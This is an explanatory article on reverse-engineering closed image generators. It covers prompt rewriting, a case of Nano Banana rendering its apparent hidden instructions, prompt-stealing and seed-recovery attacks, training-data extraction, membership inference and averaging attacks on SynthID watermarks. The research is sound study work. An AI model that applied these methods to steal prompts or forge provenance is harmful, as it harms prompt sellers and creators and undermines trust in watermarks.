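DALL·E 2's poor spelling made the evidence stronger. Offert and Phan note that it often drew roughly the right letters for a word but arranged them wrongly. Jamie Simon, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told New Scientist that coherent text was rare in generated images unless it was in the prompt. Garbled text would have been much weaker evidence. Daras and Dimakis (2022) reported in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* that the nonsense phrase "Apoploe vesrreaitais" seemed to mean birds. Another phrase meant bugs only "sometimes", which could be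 coincidence.

OpenAI said it applied the technique only to prompts that left out race or gender, so a prompt that specifies both can serve as a control. The extra words should then disappear. If they still appear, the image model itself is the more likely source.

An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to New Scientist that the company modified "underspecified" prompts by adding a race and gender, "with weights based on the world's population". The company's announcement had accurately described the change as "system level", but had not explained that this meant editing customers' prompts.

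The share of signs with added words gives only a minimum for how often OpenAI added them, since the model could receive an extra word without writing it on the sign. The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases* reports that the words appeared only occasionally.

### DALL·E 3's rewritten prompts

OpenAI told developers in its DALL·E 3 documentation, quoted in the forum post *Dalle-3 is unusable via API*, that the system rewrote every prompt for safety and to add detail, and that it returned the new text with the picture. When testers for Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* typed "generate a banana" in spring 2024, DALL·E 3 expanded the prompt into a paragraph about a ripe, unpeeled banana on a white background.

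The returned text can show which part of a system made a mistake. In the forum thread *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, one customer described asking for OpenAI's logo on a green background. The rewriter replaced the logo with "an emblem that depicts the concept of openness and artificial intelligence", and the customer got a green coin with a dollar sign. Someone who saw only the coin might have blamed the image model, which never received the request for a logo.

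The rewriting also varies from one attempt to the next. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, which covers its own DALL·E 3 service, warns that one prompt can lead to many image variants for this reason. An investigator who repeats a request therefore sees the combined effect of the rewriter and the seed. Another customer in the forum thread kept the prompt unchanged but still got a different picture each time, and asked OpenAI to add a seed setting.

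A rewriter can change a system's apparent ability too. *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark of difficult image requests, gave GPT-Image-2.5 a strict score of 14.9 and Google's Nano Banana Pro 23.9. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first, GPT-Image-2.5's score rose to 33.0. Another rewriter, PromptEnhancer-32B, made almost no difference. Two closed services with equally good image models may therefore score differently because of their rewriters.

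### Nano Banana's refrigerator magnets

Max Woolf's experiments with Nano Banana in November 2025 began when he asked for a newspaper cover showing a version of Sonic the Hedgehog with Barack Obama, and the model added a sensible caption that included one of Sonic's nicknames. Either a rewriter had added those words to the prompt, or the image model had generated them itself.

To find out, Woolf asked for a picture of the text that came before the request. If a rewriter had replaced the prompt, the original might have appeared. Instead, the picture showed the refrigerator magnets, with what seemed to be Google's own instructions. When Woolf asked for the current text, the model reproduced the request, except for the word "image". Woolf thought the instructions implied that Google had a rewriter, but doubted that it was active in these tests. The model's own language ability was the more likely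 source of the caption.

That ability is also a reason to doubt the magnets. When Woolf asked for a picture of a short program that computes Fibonacci numbers, Nano Banana wrote mostly sensible code that wasn't in the prompt. A model that can write a program can also write a plausible set of instructions. In the VTBench tests, GPT-4o similarly "transcribed" illegible abstracts as fluent scientific prose. DALL·E 2 could barely spell, so a correctly written word probably came from its prompt. Legible text from newer models is weaker evidence because the model may have made it up.

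Repetition can help to separate real instructions from invented ones. Woolf asked for individual parts of the instructions, and the results seemed to match the first picture. Invented text would probably vary more, although a model might invent the same likely-sounding rule every time. Unusual details, such as the ban on particular buzzwords, are better evidence than general advice that any model could guess. But only Google could confirm the wording, as OpenAI confirmed what it did to DALL·E 2's prompts.

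### Estimating a prompt from a picture

Most pictures contain no such text, so an investigator has to estimate the prompt from what the picture shows. The simplest method is captioning, in which a network describes the picture one word at a time. Captions are fluent but often too general. In *Towards Effective Prompt Stealing Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), Zhao, Wang and colleagues showed that the captioning network BLIP described the superhero Black Panther as a "hero in all black costume", a prompt that could easily lead an image generator to produce Batman. Captions also tend to miss modifiers, the phrases that set a picture's style, such as "oil painting" or "cinematic lighting".

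Another method searches for text that matches the picture according to CLIP, the network that links pictures to captions:

$$p^* = \arg\max_p \cos\big(f_{\text{text}}(p),\, f_{\text{image}}(x)\big)$$

Here $f_{\text{text}}$ and $f_{\text{image}}$ are CLIP's two encoders, $p$ is a candidate prompt and $x$ is the picture. CLIP is public, so the search needs no access to the generator. The program PEZ repeatedly changes the words to raise the score, but it often produces gibberish. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) gives "horse cat 8k!!" as an example. CLIP Interrogator produces more readable prompts because it starts with a caption and adds modifiers from a list.

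A trained predictor instead learns from pairs of prompts and pictures. An early example is PromptStealer, which Xinyue Shen and colleagues published in 2024. It uses one network to describe the subject and another to choose from 7,672 modifiers. Its training pictures came from Stable Diffusion, and it can't suggest a modifier that isn't on its list, so it adapts poorly to other generators and unusual styles.

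### Prometheus and the marketplace images

Zhao and colleagues ran one of the few tests that include closed generators. They collected 24 pictures and their prompts from PromptBase and AIFrog, two websites where people sell prompts. The pictures covered eight styles, with three in each. Two styles came from DALL·E, two from Leonardo.ai, one from Midjourney and three from Stable Diffusion. The prompts averaged 32 words.

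Their method, Prometheus, starts with a BLIP caption $p$. It then generates up to 400 more captions of the same picture, extracts phrases from them, and adds these to a list of common modifiers. It ranks each phrase $m$ by how much it improves the match with the picture:

$$F(m) = \cos\big(f_{\text{text}}(p+m),\, f_{\text{image}}(x)\big) - \cos\big(f_{\text{text}}(p),\, f_{\text{image}}(x)\big)$$

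Finally, it tries the best phrases one at a time on an open generator that stands in for the closed one. It keeps a phrase only if the new picture is sufficiently closer to the target. The search uses up to 200 trial pictures and takes about two minutes.

Zhao and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the recovered prompt was close enough in meaning to the original. They measured similarity with Sentence-BERT, a language network that gives a score near 1 to two texts with the same meaning, and set the threshold at 0.8. The table shows success rates on the marketplace prompts. For a single picture, the stand-in generator was Stable Diffusion 3.5.

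| Method | One picture | After changing the subject | Several pictures in the same style |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 16.7% | 29.2% | 27.1% |
| CLIP Interrogator | 27.1% | 22.9% | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o's description | 33.3% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| PromptStealer | 37.5% | 54.2% | 75.0% |
| Prometheus | 62.5% | 70.8% | 79.2% |

Prometheus was clearly best with one picture, but its rate is uncertain. Its result of 62.5% on only 24 pictures is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 43% to 79%, even if the pictures are independent. Zhao and colleagues don't report separate rates for each generator, so Prometheus might have worked on all three Midjourney pictures or on none. They also tested prompts written for DALL·E, but open models generated the pictures, so that test didn't measure how well prompts can be recovered from DALL·E's own images.

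The middle column measures whether a thief could reuse the prompt for another subject. Its rates are mostly higher, perhaps because the researchers supplied the new subject, so that part of the prompt was certain to be right.

The older methods nearly caught up when given several pictures, because a language model could combine the guesses and discard details specific to one picture. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Prompt Template Stealing for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) treats this as a separate task, in which the attacker looks for a reusable template. A seller who displays many examples of one style therefore makes the template easier to steal.

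### Original words and similar pictures

A successful recovery may not contain the original words. One of Zhao and colleagues' target prompts asked for a hyperrealistic sculpture of two Mickey Mice "talking in a concert hall". Prometheus's version has them "talking on stage" and adds "orchestra", "auditorium" and "Mickey Mouse statue". This could produce much the same picture, but it wouldn't prove the seller's exact wording. The threshold of 0.8 isn't very strict, since BLIP's plain captions averaged 0.71 in the same test.

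Many recent methods don't try to recover the original wording. *PromptEvolver* (Buchnick, Shamsian and colleagues, 2026) looks only for prompts that reproduce a picture. The researchers had the vision-language model Qwen3-VL write 60 descriptions and kept the one whose generated picture came closest to the target. This simple method matched or beat most of the older ones. Their main method, also called PromptEvolver, repeatedly combines and edits the best descriptions. It did slightly better, and people preferred its pictures in 521 of 956 comparisons. The researchers used an open generator, so the paper doesn't show how well either method works on a closed one.

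*PROVE* (Mallick, Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) describes each object in a picture separately and checks the descriptions against the image. Its prompts reproduced pictures better than those from most competing methods, but their average Sentence-BERT similarity to the original prompts was only 0.47 with one open generator and 0.49 with another. Different prompts can produce nearly the same picture, and the pixels may not contain enough information to show which one was used.

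When a closed generator rewrites prompts, even a perfect recovery method would find only the text that the image model received. For the Brookings picture, that would be the paragraph about a ripe banana rather than the request "generate a banana". To recover the customer's words, an investigator would also have to undo the rewriting, and many different requests could lead to the same paragraph.

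### Finding the seed

A diffusion model's seed produces noise that affects where objects appear in the picture and how they look, so the same prompt can give a very different result with another seed. Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues (2025) measured this with 1,000 prompts in *Prompt Pirates Need a Map*. Changing the seed altered the picture more than changing one modifier did, with median LPIPS differences of about 0.7 and 0.4. A search that compares pictures may therefore reject the right prompt because it used the wrong seed.

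Their program, SeedSnitch, uses the fact that denoising doesn't completely erase the starting noise. It runs the picture through the generator's encoder to get a compressed array $z$, generates the noise $\epsilon_s$ for each possible seed $s$, and chooses the seed with the smallest average squared difference:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i-\epsilon_{s,i})^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\epsilon_{s,i}^2 - \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,\epsilon_{s,i}$$

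The sum of $z_i^2$ is the same for every seed, and the average of $\epsilon_{s,i}^2$ is always close to 1. The result therefore depends mainly on the last term, which measures how strongly the picture's array correlates with the noise.

Even a faint correlation is enough to identify the seed because each array holds 32,768 numbers. At that size, unrelated noise typically has a correlation of about 0.006 with the picture's array, and the highest chance correlation among 4.3 billion wrong seeds would be about 0.034. The right seed stands out if its correlation is still slightly higher than that after denoising.

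The search is practical only if the number of possible seeds is limited. The reference program for Stable Diffusion 3.5 picks from 100,000 seeds, and SeedSnitch found the right one for all 1,000 test images, in about 85 seconds each. Several other popular programs generate noise with a standard routine that uses only the last 32 bits of the seed, which leaves about 4.3 billion possibilities. Mächtle and colleagues searched that whole range for 50 pictures they knew came from this routine, taken from CivitAI, a site where users share generated images. They recovered every seed, in about 140 minutes each. At the same speed, searching a 64-bit range would take more than a million years.

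Knowing the seed improves prompt recovery only slightly. Mächtle and colleagues built PromptPirate, which finds the seed and then tries different combinations of modifiers with the noise held fixed. With a wrong seed, its scores fell by an average of 5%. In a test where the methods also had to identify the subject, PromptPirate produced more faithful images than PromptStealer, but PromptStealer's text was closer in meaning to the original prompts (0.61 compared with 0.51, measured by CLIP similarity).

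None of this transfers easily to a closed service. SeedSnitch needs the generator's encoder and the exact routine that produces the noise, and closed services usually provide neither. Upscaling or editing the image would also disturb the noise array. Midjourney 4 to 5.1 may be the closest case, because its pictures fit Stable Diffusion 2's public autoencoder, but an investigator still wouldn't know how Midjourney generated its noise or how many seeds it allowed. An autoregressive generator makes a random choice at each token, so it may have no single noise array.

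An alternative is to train a classifier to recognise which seed produced an image, as Xu and colleagues did for 1,024 seeds with almost perfect accuracy. But training requires images with known seeds, which a customer can't get from a service that neither reveals seeds nor lets users set them.

### Harm to prompt sellers, and defences

Someone who recovers a prompt can use it without paying for it, or resell it on another site. Shen and colleagues estimated that PromptBase's 50 top sellers sold about 45,000 prompts for $186,525 over nine months in 2022. That is a modest $4 or so per prompt, or roughly $3,700 per seller. Zhao and colleagues measured how well theft can work, but not how much sellers have lost. Prompt recovery also has legitimate uses. In *PROMPTMINER*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) mention tracing an image's origin and checking watermarks.

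Altering the sample pictures gives sellers little protection. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, random noise lowered Prometheus's success rate only from 62.5% to 58.3%. Text printed across the picture lowered it to 41.7% but spoiled the advertisement. The researchers also designed PromptGuard, which makes small changes to the pixels that mislead the captioning network and CLIP. It lowered the success rate to 27.8%, but the rate rose to 67.9% when the attacker switched to a different version of BLIP, so the seller would have to know in advance which networks a thief will use.

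Seeds are easier to protect. Mächtle and colleagues recommend a cryptographic random number generator with 256-bit seeds, which would make searching for the seed hopeless. Producing the noise would take about eight times as long, but this step accounts for less than 0.04% of the time needed to make a picture. The change can't protect pictures already published. Hugging Face, which maintains one of the affected programs, acknowledged the problem but told the researchers it planned no immediate change.

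## Inferring what a generator was trained on

Image generators sometimes reproduce a picture from their training data almost exactly, which researchers call memorisation. A near-copy is the strongest evidence about training data that a closed generator's outputs can provide. A familiar mark, such as a photo agency's logo, shows only that the generator learned from some pictures with that mark. Membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given image was in the training data, could in principle detect pictures that the generator never copies. But it usually needs measurements that closed services don't provide, and on large diffusion models the standard tests do little better than guessing.

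### Extracting pictures from Stable Diffusion and Imagen

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023, usually cited as Carlini et al.) reported the founding experiment. A new seed normally gives a different picture, so if many seeds give nearly the same picture for one prompt, the model has probably memorised that picture.

They mainly targeted Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose training images and captions are public. They focused on images with many near-duplicates in the training data, because models are much more likely to memorise these. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in all. For each caption, they looked for a group of at least ten pictures that all nearly matched one another. Plain grey backgrounds caused false matches, so they divided each picture into 16 tiles and compared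 two pictures by their least similar pair of corresponding tiles.

They then compared these pictures with the training images, using the distance

$$\ell_2(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1 and $d$ is how many there are. A picture counted as a copy if the distance was at most 0.15, a typical error of about 38 steps out of 255. Saving a picture as a JPEG at quality 50 changes it by about 0.02. By this measure 94 pictures were copies, and checking the 1,000 likeliest candidates by eye raised the total to 109.

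That is about one copy for every 3,200 captions, even though the team had chosen the captions most likely to produce copies. Most of the copied images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. A photographer whose picture appeared online only once therefore learns almost nothing about whether a generator was trained on it from failing to get a copy.

The team also tested Imagen, a closed Google model. They generated 500 pictures for each of the 1,000 most duplicated captions and found 23 memorised images. Nasr and colleagues call this a much higher rate than Stable Diffusion's, but the 350,000 captions they used for Stable Diffusion included many with fewer duplicates. Their test on unusual images is a fairer comparison. Imagen reproduced three of the 500 training images that were least like the rest, and all three appeared only once in the data. Stable Diffusion reproduced none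 of its 10,000 most unusual images.

A customer could not have run the Imagen test. Several of the researchers worked at Google, and they compared the outputs with training images that the company has never published. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that earlier extraction methods generally relied on outside help like this, such as known captions or a searchable training set.

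### Near-copies from Midjourney

An outsider can use captions from a public dataset to check whether some closed generators reproduce training images. In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) started with captions that made Stable Diffusion produce copies of training images. The captions came from LAION-2B, a public list of about two billion web images and their captions. Webster entered about 100 of the copy-producing captions into Midjourney 4 by hand, varying the number of denoising steps until a copy appeared.

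Midjourney produced 15 copies. Two matched the image paired with the caption, and five matched a different image in LAION. The other eight were "template" copies, which match a training image except in one region. For example, a shop may publish the same photograph of a furnished room with many different carpets. The model learns the room from these photographs and fills in a carpet of some colour.

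Midjourney probably could not have drawn one particular shop's room unless the model had learned from the photograph. But its developers may not have collected the photograph themselves, because a model can inherit memorised pictures from an older one. Webster also tested OpenJourney, a version of Stable Diffusion 1 fine-tuned on Midjourney images. It produced 73 exact copies, about as many as the 71 from Stable Diffusion 1. Midjourney 4's apparent match with Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder leaves open the possibility that Midjourney also inherited memorised pictures.

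Webster also suggested that Midjourney had removed duplicates from its training data. Stable Diffusion 2's developers had done so, and their model, like Midjourney, gave few exact copies (four) but more template copies (21). This evidence is much weaker, because Midjourney was tested on only about 100 prompts and a shorter training run or an output filter could also have reduced the number of exact copies.

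### Film stills, characters and logos

When a generator's training data is secret, outsiders can compare its outputs with famous films. In January 2024, the scientist Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen published experiments on two closed generators in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*. When Southen named well-known films, an early version of Midjourney 6 produced images nearly identical to shots from them. Prompts that named no film or character still produced Darth Vader and Luke Skywalker. The single word "screencap", with routine settings, produced images that closely resembled film frames. OpenAI's DALL·E 3, which they used through Microsoft's Bing, drew a range of trademarked characters in response to "animated toys".

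Marcus and Southen call such pictures existence proofs because they show that copying happens but not how often. The two found hundreds of recognisable characters in two weeks. Marcus later reported that Avram Piltch of Tom's Hardware had broadly replicated their results. The Washington Post tried the same approach on Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and got clips that closely resembled Netflix's "Wednesday" and the game Minecraft, according to Slashdot's *Is OpenAI's Video-Generating Tool 'Sora' Scraping Unauthorized YouTube Clips?*.

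The film frames are better evidence than the characters because each frame has a particular camera angle, lighting and facial expression, and a model is unlikely to reproduce all of them by chance. Marcus and Southen reasonably concluded that Midjourney 6 had almost certainly trained on copyrighted material, though they couldn't tell whether the company had licensed it. The frames also don't show that Midjourney had the films themselves, because studios and reviewers publish stills. One of the pictures they matched came from a toy company's photo shoot.

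A model can also learn a mark without memorising any single picture. If thousands of different photographs have the same logo in the same place, the model may learn to reproduce the logo as a normal part of a photograph. Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes drew a distorted Getty Images watermark, which became an issue in Getty's lawsuit against the developer, Stability AI. Getty puts that watermark on preview copies of its pictures, so the training data probably included many previews, although they may have come from other websites that reposted them. A sportswear logo is much less informative because it appears in so many street photographs.

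The most extensive recent test looks for recognisable subjects instead of copies. In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen generators in March 2026. Eleven were closed, including systems from OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Runway. The team, mostly from Sony AI, wrote nine prompts for each of 201 characters, celebrities and company logos. Every generator readily produced recognisable examples, and logos got through most often. All the closed systems refused some requests, but at widely varying rates.

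These rates can't be used to compare training data. A service may refuse to draw a character that its model learned from thousands of pictures. Hoag and colleagues also say they did not set out to assess training practices. Most of their prompts described the subject's appearance, in up to 60 words, and a generator might draw a passable Darth Vader from a good description of the helmet and cape alone. The one-word prompt "screencap" contains no such description, so a film frame produced from it reveals more about the training data.

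### Where a familiar character can come from

If a closed image generator draws Darth Vader, it may have learned the character from film frames, but an investigator has to rule out several other explanations before concluding that.

A generator that draws a film character may have learned it only from other people's pictures, such as fan art. CommonCanvas-XL-C is an open model trained on images whose Creative Commons licences let others reuse them. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) shows that it still draws recognisable versions of Darth Vader, Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse and Iron Man. This is probably because people publish their own photographs of costumes and toys under these licences. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) points out that models can also redraw a character in new poses and scenes without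 reproducing any particular training image. To show that a model learned from a film, an investigator needs outputs with details that fan pictures lack, such as the background of a specific shot.

The user may have uploaded a picture of the character. Investigators can't rule this out for an image found online, because the file may not record what the user supplied. They can avoid the problem by making the requests themselves, without uploads and in a new session each time.

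The service may also have looked up the character. OpenAI's Images 2.0 can search the web before it draws, and a picture it finds may not have been in the training data. If the service lets users turn search off, the investigator can repeat the request without it. The investigator can also ask, by name only, for a character who first appeared after the model's release. If the service draws that character correctly, it is probably using search, unless the company has quietly updated the model.

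Prompt rewriting further complicates this inference, because a rewriter trained on text about the films could have expanded "animated toys" into detailed descriptions of their characters. With DALL·E 3, an investigator could check for this in the rewritten prompt that OpenAI returned to developers.

Finally, the company may have trained its model on another generator's images. If that generator had learned Darth Vader from film frames, the new model could learn him from that generator's images, and its picture might look much the same as if it had trained on the frames directly. Adobe trained Firefly partly on images made by other generators.

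### How membership inference works

Most membership tests use the model's errors. A diffusion model should estimate noise more accurately in images it trained on than in new ones. The tester adds noise to an image $x$ and measures the average error:

$$\mathcal{L}(x,t)=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\big\|^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the image with noise $\epsilon$ added at step $t$, $c$ is its caption and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's estimate of the noise. If the error is below a threshold, the test labels the image a member of the training data. Training images hardly stand out when very little noise is added, because the noise is too faint for the model to estimate well in any image. They also hardly stand out when a great deal is added, because the noisy copy is then almost pure noise and the model estimates the noise well whatever the image shows.

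Nasr and colleagues got good results with a more elaborate test on small models. They trained 16 models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. For any given image, they could then compare the errors of the models trained on it with those of the other models. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test identified 71% of the training images, but an outsider can't retrain a commercial generator 16 times to run it.

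A customer can't run even the simpler test, because a closed service doesn't accept a noisy copy of an image and return its noise estimate. *Enhancing Membership Inference Attacks on Diffusion Models from a Frequency-Domain Perspective* (2025) describes "grey-box" access, in which the tester sees some of the model's intermediate results, as the usual setting for these tests. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Diffusion Models* (2023) covers tests that need only black-box access, but they are for fine-tuned models, which are usually trained many times on a small set of images.

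Autoregressive models seem to reveal more about their training images than diffusion models do. A tester can measure the probability the model assigns to each token of an image, and these probabilities tend to be higher for training images. In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) identified up to 94.6% of training images at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 6.4% for diffusion models. They also extracted 698 training images from a model called VAR-d30 by giving it part of each image's token sequence and letting it generate the rest. They extracted only five images from MAR-H, which generates its tokens with a small diffusion model.

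If OpenAI's generators are still largely autoregressive, they might be more vulnerable than diffusion models. But customers can't see token probabilities or supply the opening tokens. The models that Kowalczuk and colleagues tested had also trained repeatedly on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million images, whereas a commercial model may train on each of billions of images only a few times.

### Tests that detect the wrong difference

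Many impressive results for membership tests came from flawed comparisons. Researchers typically took training images from one collection and images the model had not trained on from another, so a test could succeed by telling the collections apart, without detecting whether the model had seen an image.

Liang and You (2024) demonstrated this with Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*. They ran three tests based on the model's errors and trained an ordinary image classifier that had no access to the model. The model's training images came from LAION, and the other images came from either MS-COCO, a separate collection of everyday photographs, or a part of LAION that the model hadn't trained on.

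| Source of the other images | Error-based tests: training images detected | Error-based tests: false positives | Classifier without the model: training images detected | Classifier without the model: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO | 21–34% | 0.7–1.1% | 90% | 12% |
| LAION | 1.0–1.2% | 0.9–1.1% | 46% | 39% |

In the MS-COCO comparison, the classifier identified 90% of the training images from the images alone, so success there is not evidence of membership. When all the images came from LAION, the error-based tests were almost useless. Of a photographer's 1,000 pictures, they would flag about 10 to 12 if the model had trained on all of them and 9 to 11 if it had trained on none.

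Liang and You think the tests failed because Stable Diffusion 1.5 saw each image only about once. Seeing an image once lowers the model's error on it very slightly, so random noise in the measurement can easily hide the difference. Many earlier studies used small models that had seen each image hundreds of times. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, found the same flaw in tests of large general-purpose models and concluded that nobody should rely on such tests to detect copyrighted training data.

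### Testing a whole collection

A signal too weak to identify one image may become clear when a tester averages it over many. Dataset inference does this by comparing the membership scores of a suspect collection with those of images that the model definitely hasn't seen:

$$T=\frac{\bar{s}_{\text{sus}}-\bar{s}_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{v_{\text{sus}}/n_{\text{sus}}+v_{\text{out}}/n_{\text{out}}}}$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is a collection's average score, $v$ is the variance of its scores and $n$ is its number of images. If the averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, $T$ is about 1.4 with 100 images in each collection, which could easily be chance. With 400 in each, $T$ is about 2.8, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Kowalczuk and colleagues needed as few as four images for an autoregressive model, compared with about 200 for diffusion models.

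Averaging also amplifies any other difference between the collections. A photographer might compare published pictures, which a company could have copied, with unpublished ones. But the unpublished pictures may be worse or more recent, and with enough images the test would detect that difference instead. To be sound, the comparison needs collections that differ only in whether the model trained on them, and few owners have images that meet this condition.

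Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, try to create the missing collection. They use a different type of generator to make a variation of each suspect image, and these variations serve as images the model hasn't seen. They then pass the originals through that generator's autoencoder, so that both collections have similar artificial texture. Finally, they model the scores of the suspect collection as a mixture:

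$$p_{\text{sus}}(s)=\pi\,p_{\text{in}}(s)+(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{out}}(s)$$

$\pi$ is the share of the collection that the developers used in training. With 1,000 suspect images, the average error in estimating $\pi$ was 6 to 8 percentage points for an autoregressive model called RAR-XXL, depending on the estimation method, but 22 to 28 points for the one diffusion model tested. The tests also did not cover the case in which the developers had used none of the images. An estimate of 20% for a diffusion model could therefore easily be a false alarm.

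All five models in these experiments had public training data, and the method needs scores from inside the model. It could help an auditor whom a company has given access, but a customer who sees only finished pictures can't use it.

### Why influence methods need the training set

An artist may want to know which training images contributed most to a particular output. Researchers call a set of images influential if a model retrained without them could no longer produce that output.

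Retraining for every possible set of images would cost far too much, so Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, start with an approximation. They adjust the model to make it worse at producing the output $\hat z$, then measure how much its error has risen on each training image $z$:

$$\tau(\hat z,z)=\mathcal{L}(z,\theta_{-\hat z})-\mathcal{L}(z,\theta_0)$$

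Here $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights and $\theta_{-\hat z}$ for the adjusted ones. A large rise suggests that the model used what it had learned from $z$ to make the output. One such search took two hours on a training set of 100,000 images, so the researchers trained another network to predict the rankings, which cut a search to a few seconds.

The original calculation requires the weights, the loss function and all the training data. The fast version still needs a training set to search, and its network learned from scores produced by the original calculation. An outsider can search a public collection such as LAION for pictures that look like a closed generator's output, but the company may not have used those pictures. Resemblance is also a poor guide to which training pictures influenced an output. In tests on models with known training data, a standard image-similarity search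 was much less accurate than the new method.

### How Adobe Firefly's training data came to light

Adobe promoted Firefly as a "commercially safe" generator trained mainly on Adobe Stock, its library of licensed pictures. In April 2024, Bloomberg's *Adobe's 'Ethical' AI Firefly Used Rivals' AI Images for Training* revealed that the training data also included images from rival generators. According to The Decoder's account of the report, about 5% of the training images were AI-generated, some of them by Midjourney. Bloomberg's evidence came from statements in Adobe's Discord group, so the reporters didn't have to infer anything from Firefly's pictures.

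The Midjourney images used to train Firefly came from Adobe Stock, where people could sell pictures they had made with AI. Tom's Guide's *Adobe Firefly used thousands of Midjourney images in training* reports Adobe's response that it checks every submission for recognisable characters, logos and references to artists' names. Such checks could keep out a recognisable picture of Darth Vader, but they wouldn't reveal what Midjourney had been trained on.

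This would have been very hard to discover from Firefly's outputs. A close copy of a known Midjourney picture would have been good evidence, but models rarely memorise a picture that appears only once or twice in their training data. A similar style would have been weak evidence, because both companies could have trained on similar pictures.

Even Adobe may not know how many of the images came from Midjourney. Contributors had to label AI-generated work but didn't have to name the generator, according to MarketBeat (2024). An investigator could estimate the share by running an attribution classifier on the AI-labelled pictures in Adobe Stock, provided the pictures on sale now resemble those Adobe used for training.

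## Recovering watermark signals and the risk of forged provenance

Adobe could easily have counted the Midjourney pictures in its stock library if each had carried a watermark. Google and OpenAI both mark their generated images with the SynthID watermark. In April 2026, a software developer claimed to have worked out SynthID's pattern from about 200 images. The published evidence doesn't show that the resulting tool can defeat Google's detector. But anyone who could copy the watermark could make a genuine photograph look AI-generated. Watermarks also complicate reverse-engineering, because a classifier may learn to recognise the watermark instead of the generator.

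### How an invisible watermark works

SynthID uses two neural networks. An encoder, unrelated to the one in an autoencoder, makes tiny changes to a finished picture, and a detector looks for those changes. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe how their team at Google DeepMind trains the two together:

$$\min_{f,g}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))),+1)+\ell(g(\tau(x)),-1)\big] \quad \text{with} \quad d(x,f(x))\le\epsilon$$

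Here $f$ is the encoder, $g$ is the detector, $x$ is a picture and $\tau$ is a random alteration, such as cropping or JPEG compression. The penalty $\ell$ is large when the detector does not output +1 for a marked picture or −1 for an unmarked one. The condition on the right limits $d$, the visible difference that the watermark makes. A stronger watermark survives more damage but is easier to see.

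Because the watermark encoder works on finished pixels, Google can use it with any image generator. Finding the watermark therefore doesn't show whether a diffusion model or an autoregressive model made the picture.

The detector gives each picture a score, which someone has to turn into a verdict. Gowal and colleagues compare the score with those of $n$ pictures known to be unmarked:

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i: s_i\ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

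The numerator is one plus the number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high as $x$. If $x$ outscores all 999 unmarked pictures, $p$ is 0.001. Flagging only pictures with a $p$ of 0.001 or less should keep the false-positive rate at or below 0.1%.

Google's own tests of SynthID-O, a version for partner companies, used a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The detector found 99.98% of the watermarks after common alterations of random strength, and 99.72% after the harshest versions of those alterations. The best competing watermark scored 90.62% and 83.37%.

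A watermark differs from both a fingerprint and a C2PA record, the signed metadata that some providers attach to their files.

| Trace | How it gets there | Who can read it | After a screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | The generator leaves it unintentionally | Anyone with enough example images | May be weaker |
| Watermark | The provider adds it to the pixels | Anyone with access to the detector | Often survives |
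| C2PA record | The provider attaches it to the file | Anyone with C2PA software | Lost |

The C2PA record holds the most information. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, it can include a file's edit history and whether anyone used AI. It is also hard to forge, because changing the record without the provider's private key invalidates the signature. SynthID offers no comparable public proof of who added the watermark. Its security depends largely on keeping its networks private and limiting access to them. Gowal and colleagues call perfect security impossible and aim instead to make attacks difficult and expensive.

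### What averaging can recover

If a watermark adds the same pattern to every picture, averaging many pictures can in principle reveal it. Consider the value of one pixel in picture $i$:

$$y_i = c_i + r + w + v_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the picture's own detail, $r$ is the generator's fingerprint, $w$ is the part of the watermark that never changes, and $v_i$ is the part that differs between pictures. Averaging largely cancels $c_i$ and $v_i$ but leaves $r$ and $w$ intact. If the varying parts have a typical size of 10 colour steps and average to zero, the mean of 200 pictures has a typical error of $10/\sqrt{200}$, or about 0.7 steps, so a constant pattern of two steps would stand out.

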